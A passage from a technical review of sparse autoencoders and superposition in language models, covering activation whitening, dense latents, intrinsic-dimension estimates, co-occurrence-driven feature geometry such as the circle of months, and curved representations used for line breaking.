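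The method brought little benefit on the residual stream of layer 15. It also failed when training began with many active latents and reduced their number later, probably because the latents' directions drifted out of the subspace in the early phase. In Evo1, it kept latents from dying only when Simon and colleagues reduced the subspace to one or two dimensions, where the latents of a large dictionary are almost indistinguishable.

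### Whitening the activations first

*Whitening* changes the activations instead of the starting weights. It subtracts the mean, rotates the activations onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so every direction has the same variance. Whitening removed all initial deaths in every model Simon and colleagues tested.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested its effect on the quality of the latents in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They compared top-k autoencoders with the ReLU type described earlier:

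| Score (higher is better) | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-k | Top-k, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Classifying texts from one latent | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Removing a misleading cue from a classifier | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Affecting only the intended class | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Whitening clearly made single latents more informative, but it reduced the explained variance by about 5%. The last two scores, which measure how well latents separate different properties, improved significantly only for ReLU autoencoders. Even with whitening, ReLU autoencoders scored lower on these than top-k autoencoders without it.

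The drop in explained variance is expected if training gives every direction equal weight, because the autoencoder is then partly trained to fit directions that may contain only noise. Sarawatula and Klindt say that their method weights directions equally, but they also describe computing the reconstruction loss after reversing the whitening, which would restore the original weights. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from reweighting and how much from easier optimisation.

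Delisle and Tan found that whitening reduced the error outside the first principal component by 39% in Qwen2.5-7B, but raised the total error to 2.4 times its previous value. Their own method, which sets aside only the first component, reduced the error outside it by 38% without raising the total. To avoid dividing by tiny numbers when whitening, they added a constant to every eigenvalue. In this model, the constant was roughly 300 times the average eigenvalue outside the first component, so whitening mainly shrank the first component and was more like their own method than it seems. In GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, whitening changed the error outside the first component by less than 2%.

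### Reconstruction and use by the model

A reduced subspace still has room for a very large dictionary. By the earlier formula, the 1,600 dimensions that recover 99% of the loss are enough for about nine million directions with pairwise cosines of at most 0.2. Wang and colleagues trained a million-latent autoencoder on such data and kept nearly all of its latents active. In a blind rating, 31 of 50 sampled latents had a clear meaning with the new starting weights, compared with 30 of 50 without them, so the revived latents did not noticeably lower quality.

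An autoencoder learns to reproduce activations, and its reconstruction loss doesn't measure how later layers use them. Delisle and Tan tested whether latents control a model's choice between "is" and "are". They selected five of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage and changed their values to match those in a sentence with a different subject. A trial counted as a success only if the verb switched, and if it stayed the same when only another noun in the sentence had changed. The success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B. When they excluded latents aligned with the first principal component from the selection, it rose to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively. Each model's dictionary and reconstruction were the same in both cases, so the reconstruction score could not have predicted the difference.

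Models are also far more sensitive to some directions than to others. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) calculated how small changes to the residual stream at the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B affect its final state. The resulting matrix had an effective rank of 6.7, computed from its squared singular values. The paper concludes that only about seven of 4,096 input directions survive and that this limits how many independent features a forward pass can carry. This conclusion is too strong, because squaring hides weaker directions that may still matter, and large changes can have effects that small ones don't reveal. The result does show that sensitivity is very uneven, but squared reconstruction error weights all directions equally. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct most of the variance and still miss a small component that strongly affects the output.

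## What a sparse code would show under the same measurements

A sparse autoencoder produces a sparse code for almost any data, so its success can't settle whether activations are sums of sparse features. Another approach is to assume that they are and calculate what each measurement would then give. These results are derived from an assumed code, not measured in a language model, and only some of them have been checked in simulations with known features.

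### The average cosine of a sparse code

Suppose a model has 100,000 features with random directions in 4,096 dimensions. At each token, 50 randomly chosen features are active, each at strength 1. The squared length of an activation is then about 50, because the overlaps between directions mostly cancel. Two activations share 50 × 50/100,000 = 0.025 features on average, so their average dot product is 0.025. Their average cosine is therefore 0.025/50 = 0.0005, which is close to the zero expected of random directions.

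Adding one feature that is always active at strength 20 adds 400 to every squared length and to every dot product, which raises the average cosine to 400/450 = 0.89. The other features are exactly as sparse and readable as before.

More generally, if feature directions are nearly orthogonal, the average cosine is at most Σ pᵢqᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of tokens on which feature i is active and qᵢ is its average share of an activation's squared length. This bound is a weighted average of the firing rates pᵢ, so if no feature were active on more than 1% of tokens, the average cosine could not exceed about 0.01. If the feature directions shared a common component, as in the construction by Garg and colleagues, 50 active features would add about 50 copies of it at every token, so the activations would again have a dense component. Average cosines of 0.6 or more therefore indicate dense components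 in addition to any sparse features, and are not evidence against the sparse features.

The artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* have almost no component shared by all activations. The benchmark has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time, and a constant offset of length 0.5. The average activation has a length of 28, so the offset adds only about 0.0003 to the average cosine. The offset would need a length of roughly 34 to match the average cosine of 0.6 in GPT-2's middle layers.

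The closest check by simulation is *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026), in which Liu, Issa and colleagues randomly projected known sparse features into fewer dimensions. They compared two networks that have identical features but represent them in unrelated directions, using dot products to measure how similar inputs are within each network. They derived that the correlation between the two networks' dot products is about d/(d + m), where d is the number of dimensions and m is the number of features, and their simulations closely matched their formulas. For 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 features, the correlation would be 0.04. The features can still be recovered if d is larger than roughly k·ln(m/k), where k is the number of features active at once (380 here). The derivation assumes that features have a mean of zero and equal variance, so it leaves out dense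 offsets.

### Why the spectrum would decay

If features are independent, the covariance of the activations is the sum of vᵢaᵢaᵢᵀ over all features, where aᵢ is a feature's direction and vᵢ is the variance of its strength. For random directions, the centred participation ratio is approximately given by

1/PR = 1/d + 1/F,

where F = (Σvᵢ)² / Σvᵢ² is the participation ratio of the features' own variances. With 100,000 equal features, F is 100,000 and the result is 3,935, close to the maximum of 4,096. Changing the firing rates or strengths gives very different results:

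| Sparse code with 100,000 features | Average cosine | Participation ratio, centred |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates and strengths | 0.0005 | 3,935 |
| The same, plus a feature always on at strength 20 | 0.89 | 3,935 |
| The same, plus a feature on half the time at strength 20 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| Unequal firing rates | 0.05 | about 1,050 |
| Unequal strengths | at most 0.0005 | 87 |

In the fourth row, the i-th most frequent feature is active on a fraction 5.5/(i + 11) of tokens, so the most frequent one is active on 46% of tokens, and the average number of active features per token is still 50. In the last row, all features are equally frequent, but the squared strength of the i-th feature is proportional to 1/i. The feature directions are random and nearly orthogonal in every row.

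Unequal firing rates are realistic, at least for latents. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that firing frequencies in three top-k autoencoders roughly followed a power law with exponents between −1.0 and −1.2, though the frequencies of the rarest latents fell off faster. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette and Xiao, 2026) proved that when the variances of the inputs follow a power law with an exponent steeper than −1, the spectrum after a random projection has the same exponent, up to logarithmic corrections. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs rather than sparse ones, but for a purely linear projection only the variances of the inputs affect the spectrum.

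Real feature directions probably aren't random either. In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), the spectrum of the latents' directions decayed as a power law, more steeply than that of the activations. Overlapping directions would make the activations' spectrum less even than the formula predicts.

A realistic sparse code should therefore produce a decaying spectrum. The spectrum is almost useless for estimating the number of features. Increasing the number of equal features from 100,000 to a million would raise the participation ratio only from 3,935 to 4,079, and random noise with no features would give 4,096.

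### Fifty active features don't give an estimate of fifty

With unlimited data, activations with 50 features active at a time would have a local dimension of 50, provided that the features' strengths vary continuously. All activations with the same 50 active features would fill a flat 50-dimensional piece of the space, and each activation's nearest neighbours would lie in its own piece. Because this reasoning assumes unlimited data, nearest-neighbour estimates of about 20 from a finite sample do not imply that about 20 features are active.

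In a sample of realistic size, no two activations share an active set unless features tend to occur together. There are about 10¹⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 features out of 100,000. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes this part of its assumptions, with far more patterns of active features than features. In a sample of 10,000 activations from the equal code, more than 97% of pairs have no active feature in common, and a typical activation shares two features with only about three others. Nearly all pairs are then equally unrelated, and their distances bunch together. The average squared distance is 100, and the nearest neighbour's is still about 92. Because TwoNN treats nearly equal distances as a sign of high dimension, its estimate can be far above 50. Rough calculations for 10,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions give:

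| Active features | TwoNN estimate |
|---|---|
| The same 50 for all activations, normally distributed strengths | about 33 |
| A random 50 each time, nearly equal strengths | about 350 |
| A random 50 each time, strengths spread evenly from 0 to a maximum | about 100 |

The last estimate is lower than the second because variable strengths make some activations much shorter than others. Short activations are relatively close to all the others, so distances vary more.

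More data would hardly improve the estimate. Capelli (2026), in *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates*, tested the estimator on simulations of a small molecule whose shape has exactly 24 independent dimensions in the chosen description. The estimate rose from 7.6 with 100 samples to 15.6 with 200,000 and had still not levelled off. For smooth data of dimension d, the leading error is proportional to N^(−2/d), where N is the sample size. If d is 50, taking ten times as many samples reduces this error by only 9%. Capelli concludes that estimates from samples of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

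*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats such estimates as lower bounds, because the sample size needed grows exponentially with the dimension. That is reasonable for a densely sampled smooth surface, but not in general. The estimates for both codes with random active sets exceed 50, the dimension of a single piece, and noise can also push estimates up. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), TwoNN overestimated the dimension of spheres by factors of about 2 to 18 from only 500 noisy points, including an estimate of 18.7 for a true dimension of 1.

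The estimates for real language models, mostly between 5 and 40, are well below the 100 to 350 that independent features would give. This counts against features that are active independently with similar strengths, but not against sparse codes in general. Estimates would be lower if certain features usually occur together, so that neighbours share most of their active features. Clusters or a very uneven spectrum could also lower them. It would be easy to simulate this directly by applying TwoNN to artificial activations built from known features. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) already builds such activations to study how well two classes separate, and it applies TwoNN to differences between real activations.

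### A spiky space

A sparse code would also give the space a spiky shape that none of these measures capture. The activations would lie near very many flat pieces that cross one another, with almost nothing in between. The midpoint between two activations would usually be off every piece, because it would contain about 100 features at half strength. A cloud of normally distributed vectors with the same mean and covariance has the same spectrum and nearly the same average cosine, but its midpoints are not unusual.

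The difference is hard to see in most directions, because many small overlaps add up to a nearly normal distribution. Along one feature's direction in the equal code, the reading is about 1 on one token in 2,000. On all other tokens it is interference, with a standard deviation of √(50/4,096) = 0.11.

In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) tried to detect sparsity directly. They fitted a dictionary to the activations and calculated how many features each activation needed, adding a penalty for whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. On artificial data with known features, this score was close to the true number of active features up to about 20, then levelled off. The token embeddings of several BERT, GPT-2 and other small models scored much lower than normally distributed data, as did the activations at every layer of four BERT models, which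 supports sparsity in these models. But Deng and colleagues warn that the method may fail when there are far more features than dimensions, the case that matters most for superposition, because sparse data then look approximately normal.

Another test is to change a model's activations and measure how it responds. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 in random directions and measured the change in its predictions. For real activations, the predictions hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. For random vectors with the same mean and covariance, they changed even under small rotations. Superposition could explain this difference, since a model that stores overlapping features needs to suppress small amounts of interference. The experiment shows that the mean and the spectrum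 miss some structure that affects how the model responds. It doesn't show that this structure is a sparse code, because a model might also be stable around tight clusters or a curved surface, and Heimersheim and Mendel say that there may be a trivial explanation.

### Dense latents

If real activations combine dense components with sparse features, a sparse autoencoder should have to represent both. Many autoencoders do contain latents that are active on 10 to 50% of tokens. Researchers had suspected that these dense latents were artifacts of the training method.

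In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents reflect something in the activations, using layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder learned dense latents again. Dense latents therefore do reflect something in the activations. But the experiment can't show that each one represents a single dense property, because removing the subspace would also remove a group of sparse features that are often active in it. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are mixtures of such sparse features.

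Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's strength can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two of them to describe a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. Some of these quantities have recognisable functions:

- Some track the position of a token in its sentence, paragraph or text, mostly in early layers.
- Some in the middle layers follow whichever topic is current. Pushing the model along such a direction shifted its output towards a topic from that text, but the same direction stood for other topics elsewhere.
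- In layer 25, 21 dense latents raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a certain letter. They make up a fifth of the dense latents there, which implies only about 105 in total.
- Others lie in directions with little direct effect on the choice of the next token. Removing one of these changed how confident the model was.

These categories cover fewer than half of the dense latents, and the analysis is mostly limited to one model. One pair of dense latents matches most of the first principal component, but the others do not lie mainly in the top five components, so dense latents don't simply reproduce the directions of highest variance.

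These pairs also don't explain a high average cosine, because a quantity that is positive as often as negative adds variance but no offset. An autoencoder can store a truly constant offset, like the feature at strength 20, in the constant vector that its decoder adds to every reconstruction, so the offset needs no latent. Dense latents are therefore evidence of dense components that vary, and nearly constant ones show up in the average cosine instead.

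### What autoencoders leave unexplained

Part of each activation is missing from the reconstruction. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They describe an activation as

x = Σ wᵢyᵢ + Dense(x),

where the yᵢ are feature directions, only a few of the weights wᵢ are nonzero, and Dense(x) is whatever a sparse sum can't capture. The error then has three parts: features that the autoencoder has not learned yet, the dense remainder, and mistakes that the autoencoder itself introduces.

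Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation to the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error. The map explained 15 to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. In the middle layers, the predictable part of the error shrank as autoencoders grew, as expected if it consists largely of features not yet learned. The unpredictable part stayed about the same size when the number of active latents also stayed about the same. A new autoencoder trained on the predictable part left 54% of its variance unexplained, and one trained on the unpredictable part left 59%.

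A test of this reading used artificial activations made from an autoencoder's own latents. The predictable error tracked the amount of dense noise added to the activations (correlation 0.98), and the unpredictable error tracked noise added to the reconstruction (0.90). This suggests that the constant floor in real models comes mainly from the autoencoders' mistakes. A dense remainder, Dense(x), would be part of the predictable error, mixed with unlearned features, so its size is still uncertain.

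The check failed on a code much like the one with 100,000 equal features. When Engels and colleagues used 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time and frequencies or strengths that followed a power law, the method gave wrong answers even without noise. They take this as a sign that random directions are a poor model of language model activations. The same caution applies to the derivations above, which show what sparse codes can produce but not the details of real ones.

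Engels and colleagues also found that a linear function of an activation predicts its squared length almost perfectly. They consider this encouraging because the same is true of sums of nearly orthogonal features that are either off or on at a fixed strength. For such sums, the linear function adds the squared strength of each active feature. But a large offset can have the same effect. If activations vary along the offset's direction, an activation's position along that direction largely determines its length, whether or not the rest of the activation is sparse.

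### A few factors instead of many features

Superposition might not be necessary to explain activations. A small number of continuous factors could generate them, and sparse autoencoders could be splitting these factors into separate features.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, give the best evidence that transformers can work this way. They trained small transformers on sequences produced by five hidden processes. Each token combined the outputs of all five, and nothing in the data indicated that there were five parts. To predict the next token, a model has to track what the earlier tokens imply about the state of each process. This takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions if the model tracks all combinations of states together, but only 10 if it tracks each process separately, with two dimensions for each.

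The trained models used the second method, tracking each process separately. Ten principal components held 95% of the variance, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135, and each process had its own subspace, orthogonal to the others. A model with 480 coordinates gave similar results, so the separation wasn't due to a lack of space. Even when interactions between the processes made separate tracking inaccurate, models began with it and added dimensions only later in training.

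This shows that low dimension can result from learning the structure of the data well, but the data had only five factors by design. In Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues needed almost 4,000 components of the residual stream to recover 99% of the loss, so the activations can't come from a handful of factors that vary within small flat subspaces. A few factors could still generate them by moving along strongly curved surfaces, like the closed curve in 1,000 dimensions described earlier.

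An autoencoder trained on data of this kind can use many latents for one factor, with each latent covering a stretch of the surface and overlapping its neighbours. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls this *tiling*. An autoencoder with millions of latents therefore may not have found millions of features. Good scores also don't show that an autoencoder has found the real features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov found that three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9% of the known features in artificial data, although they explained about 71% of the variance. On real activations, autoencoders with partly random directions or firing patterns scored almost as well as fully trained ones, for example 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability.

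A first way to tell the accounts apart is to measure which latents fire together. Latents that tile a surface fire in smooth succession as the input moves along it, whereas latents for independent features can fire in any combination. On artificial data, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* recovered the correct groups by fitting the strength of the link between each pair of latents. If a real model's latents fell into about twenty such groups, that would favour the account with only a few factors. Latents that fire on nearly every input complicate the analysis because they appear linked to all the others.

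A more decisive test would change many properties of the same text independently, such as tense, formality and the speaker's age, and record the activation for many combinations. If each property has its own feature, changing one property should shift the activation by about the same vector whatever the other properties are. The number of independent shifts should also grow with the number of properties. Twenty continuous factors could produce a hundred separately readable shifts that add up in this way only by storing information at extremely fine precision.

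A few hundred factors in orthogonal subspaces would also pass that test, without any superposition. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to find more features that vary independently across texts than the model has coordinates. Some interference would then be unavoidable, and switching one feature on should measurably shift the readings of others.

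## Autoencoders trained on correlated words

Whether interference does harm depends on which features occur together. If a text mentions December, interference that slightly raises the reading for "Christmas" is more likely to be right than wrong. The calculations for sparse codes above and the main toy experiments behind the superposition hypothesis mostly assumed independent features, so they left out this possibility.

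### Why independent features form regular shapes

In the main experiments of *Toy Models of Superposition*, each feature switches on independently of the others, and most features are off at any time. Elhage and colleagues explain the resulting shapes by sorting the training loss according to the number of active features. If n features are each off with probability S, the loss is

L = (1 − S)ⁿLₙ + … + (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹L₁ + SⁿL₀,

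where Lₖ collects the errors on inputs with exactly k active features. With five features that are each on 5% of the time, exactly one is on in 20% of inputs, and two or more are on in only 2%. Training therefore mostly reduces L₁, the error when a single feature is active.

When only feature j is on, the reading of any other feature i is pure interference, proportional to the dot product aᵢ·aⱼ. If the product is negative, the ReLU sets the reading to zero and the overlap causes no error. If it is positive, it causes an error, which a slightly negative bias can remove if the overlap is small. Finding the best arrangement then resembles the physics problem of placing mutually repelling charges on a sphere, and the solutions are often regular shapes. In networks with 400 equal features and 30 dimensions, the features formed small groups, such as opposite pairs on a line, triangles in a plane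 and tetrahedra in three dimensions. Features in different groups were perpendicular, so they did not interfere. Elhage and colleagues suspect that such regular shapes are at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

Elhage and colleagues also tried features that occur together. If there was room, the network placed them at right angles. With less room it placed them close together, and with even less it merged them into their principal component. In one experiment, six features were split into three pairs that always switched on together. When the features were very sparse, the network arranged them in a hexagon with partners side by side, and when they were less sparse, it merged the partners. Elhage and colleagues concluded that superposition and principal component analysis are complementary strategies. But their data contained only a few separate groups of features, whereas a word in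 real text is related to many others.

### When overlap helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on word statistics. Its narrow middle layer holds the weighted sum of the feature directions, Σzᵢaᵢ, and the network reads each feature back with the same direction, a bias bᵢ and a ReLU:

reading of feature i = ReLU(|aᵢ|²zᵢ + Σ(aᵢ·aⱼ)zⱼ + bᵢ),

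where the sum runs over all other features j. The first term is the signal and the second is the interference.

Two words and a single dimension are enough to show how interference can help. The network could give both words the direction 1/√2, or it could give them the opposite directions 1 and −1. Without a bias, the readings are:

| Words present | Same direction | Opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
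| Both | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Only the first | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

When two words share a direction, their readings are perfect if the words occur together, although half of each reading is interference from the other word. When they have opposite directions, the readings are perfect if only one word occurs, but the words cancel if both do. The shared direction gives a lower average squared error when the words occur together more than a quarter as often as one occurs without the other.

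The same thing happens with many features if the data are close to low rank, meaning that a few principal components hold nearly all the variance. Without the ReLU, the best network projects the data onto the top k principal components, where k is the dimension of the middle layer. The dot products aᵢ·aⱼ are then the entries of the projection matrix. If the centred data vary only within those components, the projection returns every data point unchanged, so the signal and interference on feature i add up to zᵢ. Since the signal is |aᵢ|²zᵢ, the interference is (1 − |aᵢ|²)zᵢ.

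For example, suppose that the values of the twelve months always follow a single cosine wave around the year. The data then vary in only two dimensions. The best network with two dimensions places the months around a circle, with aᵢ·aⱼ = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)/6, where θᵢ is the angle of month i. Each month's own value contributes one sixth of its reconstructed value, and the other eleven months contribute the rest.

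Weight decay favours this solution because it penalises the sum of the squared weights. A network that filters out interference needs directions with a length of about 1 to get the signals through, so their squared lengths |aᵢ|² add up to roughly the number of features. For a projection, they add up to the trace of the projection matrix, which equals the width of the middle layer. With 10,000 words and a width of 200, the sum is about 10,000 for the filtering network and 200 for the projection. The comparison is fair only if the data are close to 200-dimensional, because the projection loses all variance outside its 200 components.

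A projection also gives the activations the same variances as the data's top principal components. If a few patterns of co-occurrence dominate the text, a few directions will dominate the activations, even when all features are equally frequent and equally strong. Correlation between features can therefore also cause a sparse code to produce an uneven spectrum.

### From a circle to opposite pairs

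To test when a network with a ReLU uses each solution, Prieto and colleagues trained networks of different widths on twelve artificial months. For each sample, they drew a time of year at random and switched months on at random, with those near that time most likely to be on. Below a width of 6, the networks learned essentially the same circular pattern as networks without a ReLU. At widths from 6 to 10, they arranged the months in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove negative readings. This change may have come at 6 because six pairs need six dimensions. At a width of 12, each month had its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and the weights no longer formed a circle, although the data still had one. The circle in the weights therefore depends on compression as well as on correlated data.

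### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

To get realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out prepositions and other very common words. Each word is a binary feature, equal to 1 if the word occurs anywhere in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave about 1.6 million training samples. Unlike in a language model, the true features are known exactly. But a new block starts at every line, so neighbouring samples share 19 of their 20 lines, and the dataset contains less independent text than 1.6 million separate blocks would.

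At a width of 200, the directions of words with related meanings formed clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The science cluster had separate areas for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker at a width of 800 but returned with weight decay, as expected from the argument about squared weights. The clusters were found with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and can exaggerate clusters, but two similar methods also showed them. They appeared even among words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance. A word's direction can therefore reflect its meaning even when it is hard to tell from the activations whether the word is present.

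At a width of 1,000, the directions of the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto their top two principal components. The raw data have the same circle, because January occurs more often with February and December than with August. "Christmas" lay close to the months it occurs with. Its reading was 0.2 instead of 1 when it was the only word in the input. The other words improved the reading in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas".

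The network can both use interference and filter it. It explained more than half of the variance of "Beatles" in real samples, but almost none when the word occurred alone, so nearly all of its output for "Beatles" came from related words. When those words occurred without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU kept that output close to zero.

Prieto and colleagues call superposition *linear* if a feature's direction overlaps with others but a decoder without a ReLU can still recover the feature, and *non-linear* if only a nonlinear decoder can recover it. They counted a word as recovered if the decoder explained half of its variance. At a width of 800, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. Presumably neither decoder recovered the remaining 5,400 or so.

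The number 522 doesn't measure how often interference helps, because the definition counts even slight overlap. Frequent words may pass the test because each has a dimension almost to itself. This seems to be true of the months at a width of 1,000, where a linear decoder explained 98% of their variance. Explaining that much variance for twelve words that often occur separately takes close to twelve dimensions, so their directions can't all lie in one plane. The circle describes only the main pattern in how those directions overlap.

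Linear superposition also doesn't let a network store more independent features. It stores 10,000 words in 200 dimensions only to the extent that the words vary in about 200 ways, and it recovers unusual combinations incorrectly, such as "Christmas" without the words that usually accompany it. The 4,073 words in non-linear superposition fit the original hypothesis better because there are about five per dimension, although up to half of each word's variance may be missing.

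### From word lists to language models

These autoencoders only process lists of words, and the main evidence that the results apply to language models is that similar structure appears in both. Prieto and colleagues call their setting intentionally simple. They also trained a small transformer on Wikipedia text and found similar clusters and a circle of months, but that model was trained to list the words that had appeared so far, not to predict the next one.

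In a language model, the features "this token is January" and "this token is February" can never be active at the same token. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that exclude each other tend to point in opposite directions. The co-occurrence explanation therefore applies most directly to features that describe a whole passage. The circle formed by the vectors of month names would need another explanation.

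Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer such an explanation in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They show that how often two months occur near each other depends only on the time between them, and prove that this symmetry produces a circle in simple models of word vectors. Their predictions also match large language models. The geometry survived at moderate dimensions even when they removed every sentence containing two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable that controls the statistics of many words at once. The months presumably remain connected through other seasonal words, such as "snow".

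The symmetry is only approximate. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) computes vectors for the months from co-occurrence counts in 17 million words of Wikipedia. The months form a circle in the first two principal components, but the eigenvalues are 2.17 and 1.59, and perfect symmetry would make them equal. In the next two components, with eigenvalues of 0.88 and 0.76, the months go around a second circle twice a year.

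### Accidental and structural overlap

Features can also share dimensions without being related. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental from structural interference. Marine biology and abstract algebra rarely come up together, so a model can save space by reusing the same dimensions for both, which makes their interference incidental. The days of the week may share dimensions because the model needs their order, which would make their interference structural. A sparse autoencoder lists all of these features as separate directions and doesn't record which kind of interference they have.

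Ivanov and colleagues study the matrix F = Σaᵢaᵢᵀ, which doesn't depend on how the features are numbered, to recover which features belong together. For example, if rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails are opposite directions on a perpendicular axis, F has an eigenvalue of 1.5 in the plane and 2 along the axis, so its eigenvectors separate the two games. Ivanov and colleagues prove that if a network uses all of its capacity, in a precise sense, every feature lies within a single eigenspace of F. Toy models came close to meeting this condition in 3,200 training runs, but nobody has checked it in language models.

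But F can't show whether an overlap is accidental or structural. The toy models had independent features, so all the triangles and pairs they formed were accidental. Groups of the same shape also share an eigenspace even when they don't interfere. For example, two triangles in perpendicular planes both have the eigenvalue 1.5. To find out why features overlap, researchers need data on which features occur together, or experiments on how the model uses them.

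Some geometry arises from the task rather than from correlated features. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to tell in which of eight compass directions one American city lies from another, using each pair of cities only once. The network learned a map, from which a linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities almost perfectly. The intact network answered 98% of questions correctly. Keeping only the map's two directions lowered accuracy to 93%, and removing them lowered it to 22%. Prieto and colleagues call such features *value-coding* because the position along a direction gives a quantity such as latitude, whereas a *presence-coding* feature only shows whether something is there.

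### Circles and curves that models use

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) argue that some features of language models have more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude can be split this way, but the two coordinates of a point on a circle can't, because each constrains the other.

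To find such features, they grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by the cosine similarity of their directions. This revealed circles for days and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. They found few other clear examples and don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

They then tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as "What month is four months after January?" Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 125. They also edited the activation at the starting month's token, moving its position on the circle to another month and setting everything else to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation. Mistral also placed "very early on Monday" closer to Sunday on the circle than "very late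 on Monday". But GPT-2 answered only 10 of the 144 questions correctly, slightly fewer than the 12 expected from guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able to use it for this task.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the activations after an early layer. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components hold 95% of their variance. Removing this six-dimensional subspace clearly harmed predictions only where the next token was a line break.

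In a large dictionary that Gurnee and colleagues trained on the model, ten latents each cover part of this curve. They respond to ranges such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and two or three are active at a time. Together they reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks. Apart from this error, the curve and the latents contain the same information, but they imply different numbers of features. By a simple count, ten latents in six dimensions are in superposition, although only one quantity varies. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into similar ranges, which is evidence against the worry that larger dictionaries would keep cutting it into smaller pieces. Some latents did split further by line width.

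The directions for neighbouring counts are similar, those for counts somewhat further apart have negative cosines, and those for counts further apart still have positive cosines again. If the features are read as separate, these ripples are interference. Gurnee and colleagues show that the ripples also appear when 150 points on a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, are projected onto five dimensions. The ripples therefore arise because there are too few dimensions to represent the ideal pattern of similarity exactly.

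The model's computation depends on the shape of the curve. One attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, and the head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the end of the line is near. With a single dimension, the model could only stretch or shift the counts and would have to fit 150 distinguishable values along it. The ten latents also describe this mechanism, but in many more pieces, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax".

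### Does this geometry fit the superposition hypothesis?

Since 2024, some interpretability researchers have objected that the superposition hypothesis does not explain how features are arranged. Suppose a perfect sparse autoencoder gave the meaning of every feature and its strength on every text. If the hypothesis were complete, assigning these features random, nearly orthogonal directions would produce an equally good copy of the activation space. But in that copy, the months would not lie in order, related features would not cluster, and a head that relies on rotating a curve would no longer work. The features' meanings and strengths must therefore leave out something the model's computation depends on.

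The dot products between all pairs of feature directions determine their entire arrangement except for a rotation. Adding these overlaps to the description would therefore supply the missing structure without explaining it, which doesn't really answer the objection.

Prieto and colleagues give a better answer by deriving the overlaps from how often features occur together. The derivation is exact for a network without a ReLU. The covariance of the features and the network's width determine the top principal components, which determine every dot product. Anyone who knew the strength of each feature on every text could calculate the covariance, so the original description would already imply the circle of months. No such formula exists yet for networks with a ReLU, and the derivation doesn't cover maps or curves that a model learns because a task requires them.

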